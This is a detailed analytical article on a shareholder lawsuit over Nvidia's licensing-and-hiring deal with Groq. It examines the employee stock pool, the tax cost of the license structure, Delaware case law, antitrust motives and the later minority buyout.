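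The example also assumes that Nvidia didn't care how it divided the $20 billion, but it probably did. Stock that vests over several years gives engineers a reason to stay, and Nvidia normally keeps the unvested part if they leave. A bigger license fee would have offered neither advantage. If Groq's board had refused the pool, Nvidia might have added only some of the $3 billion to the fee, or walked away because it couldn't be sure of keeping the team.

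### Who got what

The table combines the account that Axios published in December 2025 with the plaintiffs' version from about nine months later.

| Group | What they received or lost | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Most shareholders | Cash per share based on a $20 billion valuation, with about 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of 2026 | Axios |
| Employees who moved, for unvested shares | Nvidia stock at the same $20 billion valuation, vesting over time | Axios |
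| About 50 of the employees who moved | Cash for all their stock, including the unvested part | Axios |
| Employees who stayed | Cash for vested shares and a stake in the continuing company | Axios |
| Employees with less than a year at Groq | Some money at once, because Groq dropped the usual one-year wait before any shares vest | Axios |
| Insiders | Accelerated vesting | The plaintiffs |
| Rank-and-file employees | Loss of their unvested options | The plaintiffs |

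Unlike many successful startups, Groq had never before arranged for employees or investors to sell shares, so the cash mattered more than usual. For most of them, it was the first money they had received from their stock.

The $17 billion license fee, which the complaint, according to 金融界, describes as the part that all shareholders divided, is consistent with a $20 billion valuation if the unvested equity of the employees who moved made up 15% of Groq. At that valuation, their 15% would have been worth $3 billion, the size of the pool, and the other 85% would have been worth $17 billion, the size of the fee. In that case, the pool would only have replaced equity that the employees already had, and other shareholders would have lost nothing to it.

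Any pool would match some percentage, so the match is evidence only if 15% is a realistic figure for unvested equity. It seems high, because startups often set aside 10% to 20% of their shares for employees, and at a company founded in 2016 much of that should have vested by 2025. Groq might have made large new grants to keep people, but it is more likely that the pool was worth more than the equity it replaced.

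The extra may still have been ordinary pay. If the pool had gone only to the 200 engineers in the complaint, each would have received $15 million on average, or $3.75 million a year if the stock vests over four years. Other staff moved too, so the real average was probably lower, and the vesting schedule isn't public. These are very large sums for an engineer, but AI companies were competing fiercely for people in 2025, and few experienced LPU designers worked outside Groq.

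### What the pool is worth to an ordinary shareholder

Someone who owned 0.01% of the shares the license fee was divided among would get $1.7 million of it before tax. If the whole $3 billion had also gone to shareholders, this person would have received another $300,000, or 17.6% more.

This is the most the claim could be worth, based on the pool's value when Nvidia committed it. It assumes that none of the stock replaced unvested Groq equity or paid for future work at Nvidia. Nobody seems to be arguing that, and the plaintiffs say only that "at least some" of the stock was payment for the organization. The next table shows how the claim's value changes as the legitimate part of the pool grows.

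| Part of the pool that replaced equity or paid for future work | Left for all shareholders | Extra for the 0.01% holder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | $300,000 | 17.6% |
| Half | $1.5 billion | $150,000 | 8.8% |
| 80% | $600 million | $60,000 | 3.5% |
| 95% | $150 million | $15,000 | 0.9% |

If a court divided the $600 million among all shareholders, insiders and the affiliated funds would keep part of it because they owned shares too. The plaintiffs allege that outside shareholders lost billions of dollars, according to Globes. The $3 billion pool can account for only a small part of that loss unless a judge treats nearly all of the pool as disguised purchase price.

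### Accelerated and cancelled equity

The accelerated equity may be a better target for the plaintiffs than the pool. Stock that vests over time gives employees a reason to stay, but cashing out all their equity immediately doesn't, so the cash for those 50 people is harder to defend as pay for future work at Nvidia. Axios' sources didn't name them, and it isn't clear whether they are the insiders and selected managers that the plaintiffs have in mind.

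It is also unclear whether the cash came from Nvidia or from Groq's license fee. If it came from the fee, other shareholders paid for it. If accelerated vesting increased the number of shares splitting the fee by 1%, the holder in the example above would lose about $17,000. The defendants may have an innocent explanation, because startups often promise senior people accelerated vesting when they hire them. A promise from 2022 would be much easier to defend than one the board made in December 2025.

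If Groq cancelled the options of ordinary employees, the remaining shareholders, including Serebrin and Rubin, gained a little because fewer people were dividing the same fee. Serebrin and Rubin can use the allegation as evidence that the board favored insiders over everyone else, but the cancellations would not have added to their own losses as shareholders.

### Matt Levine's objection

Levine thinks the division of the money looks normal. As the National Law Review recounts the argument, $17 billion went to Groq and $3 billion to employees who joined Nvidia, and executives and other key employees often receive extra compensation in conventional acquisitions too. If Nvidia had bought Groq outright, it would probably still have set aside stock for the engineers, and few people would have thought the stock belonged to the shareholders.

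Tom's Hardware reports a similar split in Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. That deal, reached about a month before the lawsuit, combines a purchase price with Nvidia equity for the employees who join. It is an outright acquisition, which was still waiting for approval in October, so Nvidia evidently pays this way whether or not it buys the company.

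Mogin Law concedes that paying employees to join the buyer isn't inherently suspicious. It replies that the complaint alleges considerably more than unequal payouts, such as the missing vote and the low buyout price. That describes the lawsuit fairly, but it doesn't answer Levine's argument about the stock pool, because most of the other allegations would be equally strong or weak legal claims if the pool had never existed.

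The better reply to Levine is that in an ordinary acquisition, shareholders can usually see the price and the employee packages before they vote, and can reject the deal if they think the executives are taking too much. According to the plaintiffs, Groq's outside shareholders had no such chance in December 2025. That makes an independent check of the split more important, but it doesn't show that the split was wrong.

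### What courts have done about money for insiders

Delaware courts don't treat every payment to an insider during a sale as money taken from the shareholders. Parnes v. Bally Entertainment (1999) is the most helpful case for the plaintiffs. In 1996 Hilton agreed to buy Bally, a casino company. A shareholder alleged that Bally's chief executive, Arthur Goldberg, had told potential buyers that they needed his consent and would have to give him money and Bally assets to get it. Several companies allegedly dropped out because they thought this was illegal, but Hilton agreed to his demands.

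The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because it thought the harm was to Bally, not to the shareholders. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed. It held that the shareholder was challenging the fairness of the merger itself, so she could sue for her own loss even after the merger closed.

The published accounts of the Groq complaint describe nothing this blatant. None says that Ross demanded a payoff or that another bidder left because of one, and the pool was for a large group of employees, not one executive. The payments also went to different parties. Hilton's merger gave Bally's shareholders stock in exchange for their shares, while Nvidia paid its fee to Groq. If the pool made the fee too small, Groq bore the immediate loss, so the plaintiffs have to explain why the claim belongs to them.

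Vice Chancellor Strine narrowed the Parnes rule later that year in Golaine v. Edwards, a case about Gillette's purchase of the battery maker Duracell for roughly $7 billion. The investment firm KKR, Duracell's largest shareholder, received a $20 million fee for advising on the deal. A Duracell shareholder said that KKR hadn't earned the fee and that the money should have gone to all shareholders. Strine dismissed the claim because the shareholder had no facts suggesting that the fee had made the merger price or the negotiations unfair. It wasn't enough to say that shareholders could have had the money.

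KKR's fee was about 0.3% of the Duracell deal, while the pool was 15% of the $20 billion that Nvidia committed, so it is much easier to believe that the pool affected the price. But Nvidia's stock went to engineers who then built a product for it, so Nvidia got far more in return than advice on a merger. The complaint's wording about a "discount" looks like an attempt to meet Strine's test, because it links the separate pay to a lower price for the shares. The plaintiffs will also need facts of the kind missing in Golaine, such as an early Nvidia proposal with a higher license fee and a smaller pool.

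In the Trados case, the management bonus plan took money directly from the common shareholders. Without the plan, they would have received $2.1 million of the $60 million price, after the preferred shareholders received $57.9 million. The plan gave managers $7.8 million, which took all of the common shareholders' money but only about a tenth of the preferred shareholders'. Vice Chancellor Laster criticized this but still found the price fair because the common stock had been worthless before the sale.

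Groq's directors could similarly argue that if the company's shares were worth well under $17 billion in total before the deal, shareholders received a fair price even if the board handled the pool badly. The plaintiffs would probably cite Mindbody in reply, but they would have to prove that Nvidia, like the buyer in that case, would have paid shareholders more.

Trados also explains why Groq is an unusual setting for this kind of dispute. According to McCormick, Laster observed that investors and common shareholders are most likely to disagree when a startup is neither a failure nor a "stunning success", because that is the only time one group gets most of the money while the other gets very little. Groq's $20 billion deal belongs with the successes. The plaintiffs mainly object to people being paid on their shares and then again by Nvidia, which can happen however well the startup does.

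### Amazon's purchase of Zoox

The most recent of the four cases involves Amazon, which wanted both the startup Zoox's product and its managers. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020 for $1.3 billion. Noteholders and preferred shareholders were entitled to roughly the first $1.07 billion, and common shareholders received very little. Two common shareholders sued, alleging that the chief executive, Aicha Evans, and the co-founder Jesse Levinson had favored Amazon because of what it offered them.

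Evans, whose salary was $800,000, negotiated Amazon stock worth $8 million and received a bonus of about $3.4 million. Levinson, whose salary was $300,000, was promised $5 million in Amazon stock. Both also got rights tied to Zoox's future value. In June 2025 McCormick held that these benefits alone were enough, at this early stage, to treat both of them as conflicted, even though Levinson owned about 37% of Zoox's common stock and so had a lot to gain from a higher price. That weakens any argument that Ross's shares in Groq kept his interests in line with everyone else's.

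McCormick also relied on what Evans and Levinson said about the deal. Evans had told Amazon that she and Levinson would use "every ounce of political capital" to make investors accept a high enough offer. In an interview after the sale, Levinson called it "kind of a dream come true" to keep working on Zoox with Amazon's support. Ross has given several interviews about the Nvidia deal, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may find some of them useful.

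The closest parallel to Groq's stock pool is Zoox's bonus plan, which promised employees up to 15% of the first $1 billion from a sale. Zoox's finance chief had recommended that common shareholders pay none of this, an approach that Trados had suggested would be fair. But the preferred investors never agreed to pay for all of it. A director sent the board a spreadsheet showing that one large investor would receive $230 million if preferred shareholders paid for the plan and $261 million if common shareholders did. Several meetings ended without a deal until Amazon offered to pay 30%, with preferred shareholders paying 45% and common shareholders 25%.

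McCormick found it conceivable that conflicted directors had put their own interests first in these talks. The plaintiffs had alleged enough to suggest that the deal was unfair, so the case could continue against six of Zoox's eight directors. McCormick was ruling on a motion to dismiss and did not decide whether anyone had done wrong.

The Groq plaintiffs can use the decision to argue that large awards from the buyer create a conflict, and that a judge shouldn't accept the innocent explanation before seeing the evidence. But everyone knew that Zoox's common shareholders were paying a quarter of the cost of the bonuses, because the board had negotiated it. Nobody has yet pointed to a document showing that Groq's shareholders paid for any of the pool. Zoox's common shareholders were also left with almost nothing, while Groq's received a large payout.

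The decision may also explain why the Groq plaintiffs haven't sued everyone who benefited. McCormick dismissed the claim against Amazon. It had more than doubled its first offer and helped pay for the bonuses, so she couldn't infer that it had exploited the board's conflicts. She also dismissed the claim over the sale process against Zoox's general counsel because, even if the money had motivated him, the Zoox plaintiffs hadn't shown that he did anything wrong in the negotiations. An ordinary Groq engineer who accepted Nvidia stock is in a much safer position than either.

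### Why unvested options give a weaker claim

An employee who lost unvested options has more reason to feel cheated than a shareholder who received a large check, but has less protection from Delaware law. Directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and someone with an option isn't a shareholder until they use it to buy shares. In Simons v. Cogan (1988), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to extend these duties to people whose bonds could be exchanged for shares, because they didn't yet own any. Judges have taken the same view of options. (Unvested shares can be different, because a company may already have issued them to the employee, who can then vote them and is a shareholder in the ordinary sense.)

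Option holders therefore depend mostly on their contracts. An engineer who resigned from Groq to join Nvidia would ordinarily have lost any unvested options, and Nvidia and Groq could decide what Nvidia gave in exchange. Many stock plans also allow the board to cancel unvested options without payment when the company is sold.

The deal's structure could make things worse for those whose contracts speed up vesting if a buyer takes over the company and they then lose their jobs. Groq could argue that such a clause never applied, because Nvidia didn't take over Groq. The strength of that argument depends on how the contract defines a takeover, and some definitions include a sale of most of the company's assets. Delaware law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, so an employee could also argue that Groq cancelled options in bad faith to avoid keeping a promise.

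Serebrin and Rubin are suing as shareholders, so they are not well placed to make these arguments for other people. A former colleague who wants money for cancelled options would probably need a separate claim based on the option agreement.

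## The claim that the license structure cost $3.5 billion in tax

According to Mogin Law's summary in the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that the license structure cost Groq's shareholders roughly $3.5 billion through double taxation, more than the stock pool. Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, reports that the $17 billion license fee was taxable income for Groq because Nvidia didn't buy the company outright.

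### Two layers of tax

An American corporation pays 21% federal tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on what it distributes to them. A purchase of shares avoids the corporate tax because the buyer pays the shareholders directly.

Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a startup's technology. The startup's only shareholder got the shares for almost nothing and pays 20% tax on investment gains. If the buyer takes a license, the startup pays $21 in corporate tax and distributes the remaining $79. The shareholder then pays $15.80 in tax and keeps $63.20. If the buyer purchases the shares for $100 instead, the shareholder pays $20 in tax and keeps $80. The license leaves the shareholder $16.80 worse off, which is less than the $21 of corporate tax because the shareholder is taxed on $79 instead of $100.

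No published account of the complaint shows how the plaintiffs calculated their figure, but they probably applied the 21% federal rate to the whole $17 billion fee, which gives $3.57 billion. If every shareholder paid 20% on gains, their combined loss after personal tax would be about $2.9 billion. Pension funds and university endowments, which supply much of the money in venture funds, generally pay no tax on such gains and would lose the full 21%.

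The comparison is valid only if Nvidia could have bought Groq's shares or merged with it. If Groq had openly sold all its assets and distributed the proceeds, it would have owed the same corporate tax. That is a little awkward for the plaintiffs, who argue under Section 271 that the deal was in substance a sale of assets. The two arguments are compatible, since a board can skip a required vote and also choose a wasteful structure, but winning on Section 271 would not prove that the tax was avoidable.

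### How firm the figure is

Groq's actual federal tax bill was probably below $3.57 billion, because a company can deduct losses from earlier years. Groq had raised about $3.3 billion, including $750 million three months before the deal. If it had built up $2.5 billion of usable losses, its tax would have fallen by $525 million, to about $3.05 billion. The usable amount may have been smaller, because federal law limits the use of old losses after large changes in a company's ownership, which venture funding rounds can cause.

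Payments to employees could reduce the bill further. A company that pays cash for an employee's options can normally deduct the payment as wages. Each $1 billion of such payments would have saved Groq $210 million.

State tax, by contrast, would add to the total. California's corporate rate is 8.84%, and the state has suspended larger companies' use of past losses for 2024 through 2026. If California taxed the entire fee, Groq would owe it about $1.5 billion, or $1.2 billion net of the federal deduction for state tax. But California generally taxes license income according to where the licensee uses the technology, so the share of the fee it could tax was probably well below 100%. The plaintiffs' $3.5 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of the corporate tax, though the amount on Groq's tax return could be several hundred million dollars higher or lower.

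The early reports that shareholders would receive 85% of their money up front left out this tax. 85% of the full $17 billion fee is $14.45 billion, which is more than the $13 billion Nvidia had paid at closing. After $3.57 billion of tax, about $13.4 billion of the fee would be left for shareholders, and Groq could have paid 85% of that, or $11.4 billion, out of the closing payment. The person with 0.01% of the shares would then get about $1.34 million instead of $1.7 million.

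The tax shareholders owed on this money depends on how Groq distributed it. When a corporation pays out its profits and stays in business, shareholders usually owe tax on the whole payment as a dividend. When it liquidates, they owe tax only on the amount above what they paid for their shares. At a 20% rate, an investor who had paid $40 for shares and received $79 would owe $15.80 if the payment were a dividend and $7.80 if it came from a liquidation.

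The choice could matter even more to early employees. Federal law exempts from tax up to $10 million of gain, and sometimes more, on certain startup shares held for over five years. The exemption covers sales and liquidations but not dividends. It isn't known whether Serebrin's or Rubin's shares qualified. Converting Groq Inc. into Groq LLC may have counted as a liquidation, because the tax authorities treat many LLCs as partnerships. But Groq hasn't explained how it reported the payments.

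### Nvidia's deduction

Even if Groq paid exactly $3.57 billion in tax, its shareholders may have lost less than that, because the structure also gave Nvidia a tax benefit, and Nvidia might have paid a higher price for the deal in return.

A company that buys technology and goodwill as part of a business can generally deduct their cost over 15 years, but a buyer of shares generally can't unless it makes an election that brings back the corporate tax. Deducting one fifteenth of $17 billion, or $1.13 billion, each year saves $238 million a year at a 21% tax rate. Fifteen years of those savings are worth about $2 billion today at an 8% discount rate.

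The 15-year rule probably applies even though the license is nonexclusive. It covers rights to use patents and know-how, and the value of an assembled workforce, when a buyer acquires them with a business. A company that licenses only patents, without acquiring a business, normally deducts the cost over the life of the license or patents instead. Jason (2026), in *NVIDIA Through the Lens of Its Annual Report*, a blog analysis written with AI tools, describes the $14.4 billion of goodwill as tax-deductible. The source is weak, but the claim fits the rules. Tax law has its own test for what counts as a business, so Nvidia's accounting treatment doesn't settle whether it acquired one for tax purposes.

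If $17 billion was the most Nvidia would pay for a license, it would have paid only about $15 billion to get the same technology and team by buying shares.

| | License | Share purchase at the same net cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays | $17.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Value today of Nvidia's deductions | $2.0 billion | None |
| Nvidia's net cost | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Groq's federal tax | $3.6 billion | None |
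| Left for shareholders before their own tax | $13.4 billion | $15.0 billion |

On these assumptions, the license cost shareholders about $1.5 billion, less than half of what the plaintiffs allege. The deductions may be worth less to Nvidia than the table assumes. Nvidia's tax expense for the year was about 15% of its income ($21.4 billion on $141.5 billion), partly because it gets special deductions. At that rate, the deductions would be worth about $1.5 billion and the shareholders' loss would rise to about $2.1 billion.

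The plaintiffs could reply that Nvidia wanted Groq's technology badly enough to pay $17 billion either way, which is possible and would restore their full figure. They could also point out that shareholders who receive the buyer's stock in a merger can often postpone their own tax until they sell. However, Groq's shareholders had waited years for cash, and Nvidia had plenty of it.

### Why Nvidia might not have bought the company

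The simplest explanation for accepting the tax is that buying Groq would have meant an antitrust filing and a merger review. Antitrust officials have generally treated an exclusive patent license, but not a nonexclusive one, as a purchase of assets. Hiring people isn't a purchase of assets either, so neither part of the Nvidia deal would ordinarily require a filing.

Nvidia had reason to worry about a review. In September 2020 it agreed to buy the chip designer Arm from the Japanese company SoftBank. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase, and Nvidia gave up about 17 months after the agreement, losing a $1.25 billion deposit. Nvidia also completed its purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020. Jason recounts that in September 2025 China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary ruling that Nvidia had broken the conditions of that purchase's approval.

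Groq could have been a difficult case too. The letter that Senator Warren's office published in March puts Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data center graphics processors at roughly 90% and describes Groq as an emerging competitor. The analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, also thought antitrust was the deal's main risk. On the other hand, the market for inference chips was more competitive. *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, an Indian Express article that carries the New York Times' reporting, also describes Huang as close to President Trump. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face outright, so it doesn't avoid every review, although Hugging Face doesn't design chips.

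A rough calculation shows how much certainty could be worth to Groq's shareholders, assuming that a review would have taken a year and that Groq would have returned to its $6.9 billion valuation if regulators had blocked the purchase. At the same 8% discount rate, a $17 billion offer for the shares would have been better than an immediate $13.4 billion after tax only if its chance of approval was above about 75%. For a $15 billion offer, the chance would have had to be above about 94%.

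These percentages don't reflect that the license let shareholders keep the cloud business, which makes it more attractive. They also leave out that a buyer can promise to pay the target if regulators block a purchase, which makes a purchase less risky. Even so, a board could reasonably have preferred the license without thinking that regulators were certain to block a purchase. This is a strong answer to the tax claim if the directors did compare the two options in December 2025. If Nvidia only offered a license, the plaintiffs would have to show that Nvidia would have agreed to buy the shares if asked.

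The license avoided a waiting period but didn't remove the antitrust risk. The senators asked Huang whether Nvidia had chosen a license to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Their letter cites a federal rule under which officials disregard any device used to avoid a merger filing and look at the substance of the transaction. An earlier Mogin Law article in the National Law Review reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has called such deals red flags.

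The Justice Department's inquiry concerns the same issue. The Indian Express cites two people who said the department might fine Nvidia or find no wrongdoing, but would probably not require it to undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, replied that the law is designed to encourage startups and protect the right of inventors and workers "to pursue their dreams," which is a better defense of the hiring than of the license.

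If the fine is for failing to file, Nvidia would pay very little to avoid another review like the one for Arm. The maximum penalty was a little over $53,000 a day in 2025, or about $19 million for a full year. A 17-month review would have lasted until May 2027, but Nvidia was already making the Groq-based racks in volume by August 2026.

### Who gained and who paid

Nvidia got Groq's technology early and probably the tax deduction. All of Groq's shareholders gained from the certainty of being paid, and all bore the corporate tax in proportion to their shares. The affiliated funds therefore had no obvious reason to favor a needless tax, unless keeping a stake in Groq LLC was worth more to them than their share of the tax.

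Employees who moved to Nvidia had different incentives. The $3 billion stock pool came directly from Nvidia, so Groq owed no corporate tax on it, and the employees pay ordinary income tax as they receive the stock. If Nvidia had added the same $3 billion to the license fee, Groq would have paid $630 million of it in federal tax, leaving $2.37 billion for shareholders. This tax difference gives the defendants an innocent reason for keeping the pool separate and reduces what the plaintiffs could have gained from sharing it. But it also means Ross and Madra could receive part of their reward without corporate tax being taken out first, unlike the payments on everyone's shares.

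When a buyer's preferred structure causes extra tax, sellers often ask the buyer to cover it. Groq would have needed a fee of about $21.5 billion to have $17 billion left after federal tax. Nvidia might have refused to pay that much, or the $17 billion might already have included some compensation for the tax. The plaintiffs' claim would be much stronger if the board's papers showed that nobody at Groq had asked Nvidia to cover the tax.

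Delaware law doesn't require directors to minimize a company's taxes. In Freedman v. Adams (2013), a shareholder of the energy company XTO complained that its board had paid more than $130 million in bonuses without adopting a plan that could have made them tax-deductible. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit, treating the decision as a matter of business judgment. XTO's directors had known about the possible savings but wanted to keep their freedom to set pay. Groq's directors can make the same argument if they knew about the tax and accepted it to make the deal faster and more certain. The argument would be weaker if the court applied the entire fairness standard.

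Groq's directors may be reluctant to give this explanation in full. They can safely say they wanted a deal that was certain to close. But a board paper recommending the license as a way around merger review would give the Justice Department evidence against Nvidia, on which Groq now depends, even as it helped the directors justify the tax to Vice Chancellor Will.

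## The conversion to an LLC and the buyout of minority shareholders

After Nvidia paid the license fee, Groq's board still had to distribute the money and decide who would own the cloud business. According to Mogin Law's summary in the National Law Review, the buyout of minority shareholders followed the payout and the conversion to Groq LLC, and the plaintiffs say it gave those shareholders little or nothing for the technology Groq had kept or the business it was still running.

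The conflict of interest is easier to see in the buyout than in the Nvidia deal. A higher license fee from Nvidia in December 2025 would have benefited all of Groq's shareholders, whereas any money not paid to departing shareholders in the buyout stayed in a company owned by those who remained.

### From the first payout to the buyout

Some of the license money had reached shareholders by March. Equitybee's *Groq Liquidity case study* (2026) records a distribution of $48.00 a share on March 25. Equitybee finds investors to pay for startup employees' options in return for part of the proceeds. The case study is marketing and wrongly describes the Nvidia deal as an all-cash acquisition, but Equitybee should know what its own investors received.

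The $48 a share came from the license fee and is not the buyout price. It may be only part of what shareholders got from the fee. Equitybee lists a price of $16.08 a share for Groq's August 2024 funding round, at a $2.8 billion valuation, which implies about 174 million shares. At $48 each, those shares come to about $8.4 billion, well below the roughly $13.4 billion left of the fee after federal tax. Groq issued more shares later, so $48 was the full after-tax amount if it had about 280 million shares by December 2025, but only an installment if it had far fewer.

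Rooprai (2026) relayed on May 28, in *Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports*, that investors had already received payouts and that Groq would soon make a final one, after which existing shareholders could invest in "a new company". A later version of the same Reuters story, on the website of radio station WDEZ, attributes these points to Reuters' own source.

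A final payout in mid-2026 was earlier than planned, since the schedule Axios published in December ran to the end of 2026, around the time Nvidia's remaining $4 billion was due. The final payout and the buyout may have been the same payment, though no press account confirms this. If so, departing shareholders would have received the last of their license money and little or nothing for the cloud business, which is close to what the plaintiffs describe.

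The date of the conversion is also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Groq AI Hardware Firm Settles Trademark Suit Against Groq Health* (2026) still refers to Groq Inc. on May 19, and Groq called itself Groq LLC in its announcement of August 17. Press usage is weak evidence, however, because SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) still used "Groq Inc." that same day. The May reports of a future "new company" are better evidence, and they suggest that the conversion and buyout happened in or around June. None of the published accounts of the complaint gives an exact date or a price per share.

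Mogin Law is inconsistent about the "eight weeks" in the complaint. In one passage they run from the buyout to the $3.5 billion valuation, and in another from the $650 million funding round to the $350 million round. Groq announced those rounds on June 22 and August 17, exactly eight weeks apart, so the figure almost certainly refers to the time between them. Both passages could be right if Groq completed the buyout together with the June round. If the buyout came earlier, the business had longer to gain value before August, which would help the defendants a little.

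### Who could stay

Early reports, such as The Next Web's *Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion and took its top engineers*, implied that the new company was open to all existing investors. According to the plaintiffs, minority shareholders had to give up their stakes while the affiliated funds stayed invested.

"Existing investors" most likely meant funds and other large holders. Companies usually restrict private share sales to accredited investors, which under American securities law generally means individuals with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000. Selling to others requires much more disclosure. That would be an ordinary reason to leave out former employees with small holdings, but a weak one for excluding someone who owned 0.01% of Groq and had just become a millionaire from the license fee.

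If Groq invited Serebrin and Rubin to reinvest and they declined, their complaint about the buyout would be much weaker, because they could have made up part of the loss from a low buyout price by buying into Groq LLC at a similarly low price. Mogin Law's summary lists financing rights among the benefits that went to the affiliated funds, which suggests that the plaintiffs received no such offer.

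The funds may not have been the only owners who stayed, because Groq had reportedly also planned a stake for its remaining employees. Groq may have wanted to limit ownership to a small group of active investors and current staff. Companies often prefer this, and Delaware law allows it, but shareholders who are bought out are still entitled to a fair price.

### What the remaining business was worth

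Investors valued Groq LLC at $3.15 billion before their August investment, or about $2.5 billion without the $650 million from June. A former shareholder with 0.01% would have had a claim to $250,000 of the $2.5 billion, plus roughly $1.34 million from the license fee after corporate tax.

The plaintiffs' loss would be the $250,000 minus whatever the buyout paid for the continuing business. If it paid nothing and the departing shareholders together had owned 20% of Groq, they would have lost $500 million. They would have needed to own 80% to lose $2 billion. The buyout could therefore account for much of the billions that the plaintiffs say they lost, but probably not all.

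This calculation assumes that the June money was equity and that Groq still had it in August. If investors had lent the $650 million, Groq's debt would have canceled out the cash, and the comparable value would be $3.15 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Spending the money wouldn't change the result much if it went into equipment that was still worth what Groq paid for it. The valuation may also include license money that Groq held back for taxes or legal costs. Departing shareholders should have received their part of any surplus, whatever the cloud business was worth.

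The most important missing number is the valuation for the June round, which Groq did not disclose, according to The Next Web's *Groq's $650M raise*. A lower valuation would have given the June investors a larger share of the company for the same money. The table shows what their $650 million investment would have been worth just before the August round at three possible valuations.

| Value of the business in June, before new money | Part of Groq LLC the June investors bought | Value of their stake in August | Gain in eight weeks |
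|---|---|---|---|
| $350 million | 65% | $2.05 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $1.3 billion | 33% | $1.05 billion | $400 million |
| $2.5 billion | 21% | $650 million | None |

If Groq used the same low valuation for the buyout and the June round, the funds could have gained from both. Buying out the minority cheaply would have increased their existing stakes, and their new money would have bought a larger share of the company than it should have. If Groq instead valued the business at close to $2.5 billion in June but paid the minority almost nothing, the defendants would struggle to explain why Groq used two different values at almost the same time.

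### How the affiliated funds gained

According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs say that the four affiliated funds engineered the gap between the buyout price and the August valuation, then profited by staying invested. The public evidence for this varies by fund. Disruptive and Infinitum led the June round, and Disruptive also led the August round. Groq named neither BlackRock nor Social Capital in its announcements of the two rounds. Those two funds may have kept their old stakes or invested without publicity, but only the complaint connects them to the gains.

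The warrants may have an innocent explanation. Companies often pay investors a fee or warrants for the risk of promising to buy whatever others don't take. Disruptive and Infinitum made such a promise for the June round. The explanation is weaker for BlackRock and Social Capital, which have no reported role in the guarantee. A guarantee is also worth little if the price is so low that everyone wants to invest.

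The funds also made large profits from the license fee. At Equitybee's figure of $48 a share, BlackRock roughly tripled the money it invested at $16.08 in August 2024. Social Capital led Groq's first round in 2016 at $0.97 a share, so that stake returned about 49 times its cost. Groq employees who were early shareholders gained from their shares in the same way. Staying in Groq LLC was an additional benefit that the plaintiffs say ordinary shareholders didn't get.

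### Why the value could have risen

The defendants can argue that the business was worth much less at the buyout than in August. Groq's new chief technology officer, Sinclair Schuller, and chief product officer, Rakesh Malhotra, were not due to start until July. Between the two funding announcements, Groq's stated number of developer users rose from five million to six million. Groq also joined Nvidia's partner program, and its August announcement mentioned demand for large clusters of Nvidia hardware. With $650 million in the bank, the company was also less likely to fail.

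None of this seems enough to raise a business's value from almost nothing to $2.5 billion in about two months. Most developer accounts bring in little money, and hiring two executives rarely adds billions to a company's value. The defendants would have a better case if Groq signed a very large customer contract that summer, but it hasn't announced one.

Rising prices for similar companies are a more plausible cause. The Next Web reported in June that Baseten, which also runs AI models for customers, had recently raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of up to $13 billion. But Fortune had already reported that another inference company, Fireworks, raised money at a $4 billion valuation in October 2025. Groq's board therefore had good evidence, well before the buyout, that investors would pay billions for an inference business. Groq might have been worth much less because it had lost its chip designers,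 but a value near zero would be hard to justify.

The $3.5 billion figure may be too high. New investors often get special rights, such as being repaid before other owners if the company is sold. Suppose they pay $100 for a unit of Groq LLC with this protection, while an ordinary unit is worth $80. A valuation that counts every unit at $100 would overstate the company's value. Groq hasn't published the terms of either round.

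The investors' other interests in Groq may also have affected the price. The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* reports that the round's leader, Disruptive, belongs to Groq's executive chairman, Alex Davis. Disruptive had a reason not to overpay because it was spending real money, but a high price also made its existing stake look more valuable to the people whose money it manages. Nvidia, the other named investor, sells equipment to Groq and may have been willing to pay extra to support a customer. Groq described Nvidia's investment only as "planned", and SiliconANGLE reported that the amount was not specified. According to Mogin Law's summary, the complaint says that Nvidia took part.

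The defendants can also point out that none of the 36 parties made a compelling offer, but they may not have known things the board knew, such as how soon Groq would receive the new LPX racks.

Groq may have had a tax incentive to use a low valuation. If Groq LLC is a partnership for tax purposes, federal law treats the conversion as if Groq Inc. had sold its remaining assets at market value, and taxes the gain. If those assets were worth $2.5 billion rather than almost nothing, the tax could have been up to $525 million. A board that wanted to reduce this tax might have used the same low valuation to buy out the minority shareholders. Groq would not have had this incentive if Groq LLC chose to be taxed as a corporation.

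### Converting a corporation without everyone's consent

Section 266 of Delaware's corporation law allows a corporation to become an LLC. The board approves and recommends the conversion, and then shareholders vote on it. The statute also lets a company exchange its shares for things such as cash or interests in the new entity. Groq could therefore have done the conversion and the buyout in a single step.

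Until August 2022, a conversion to an LLC needed the consent of every shareholder, so either Serebrin or Rubin could have blocked Groq's conversion alone. The legislature then reduced the requirement to a majority of the outstanding voting stock. Even under the old rule, a company could usually get the same result by merging into an LLC, which needed only a majority. If the affiliated funds and other insiders held most of Groq's votes, they could have approved the conversion without any former employee's support.

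Delaware also gives LLCs more freedom than corporations to limit fiduciary duties. An LLC agreement can remove almost all of the managers' fiduciary duties, leaving only a basic duty to honor the contract in good faith. Anyone who kept a small stake in Groq LLC may therefore have less protection than before. But Groq Inc.'s directors still owed the corporation's shareholders full duties when they set the buyout price, so the agreement can't excuse what they did before the conversion.

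### The right to a price set by a judge

The legislature removed the veto in 2022 and, in exchange, extended appraisal rights to conversions. Section 262 lets shareholders who object to certain transactions refuse the offered price and ask the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of their shares.

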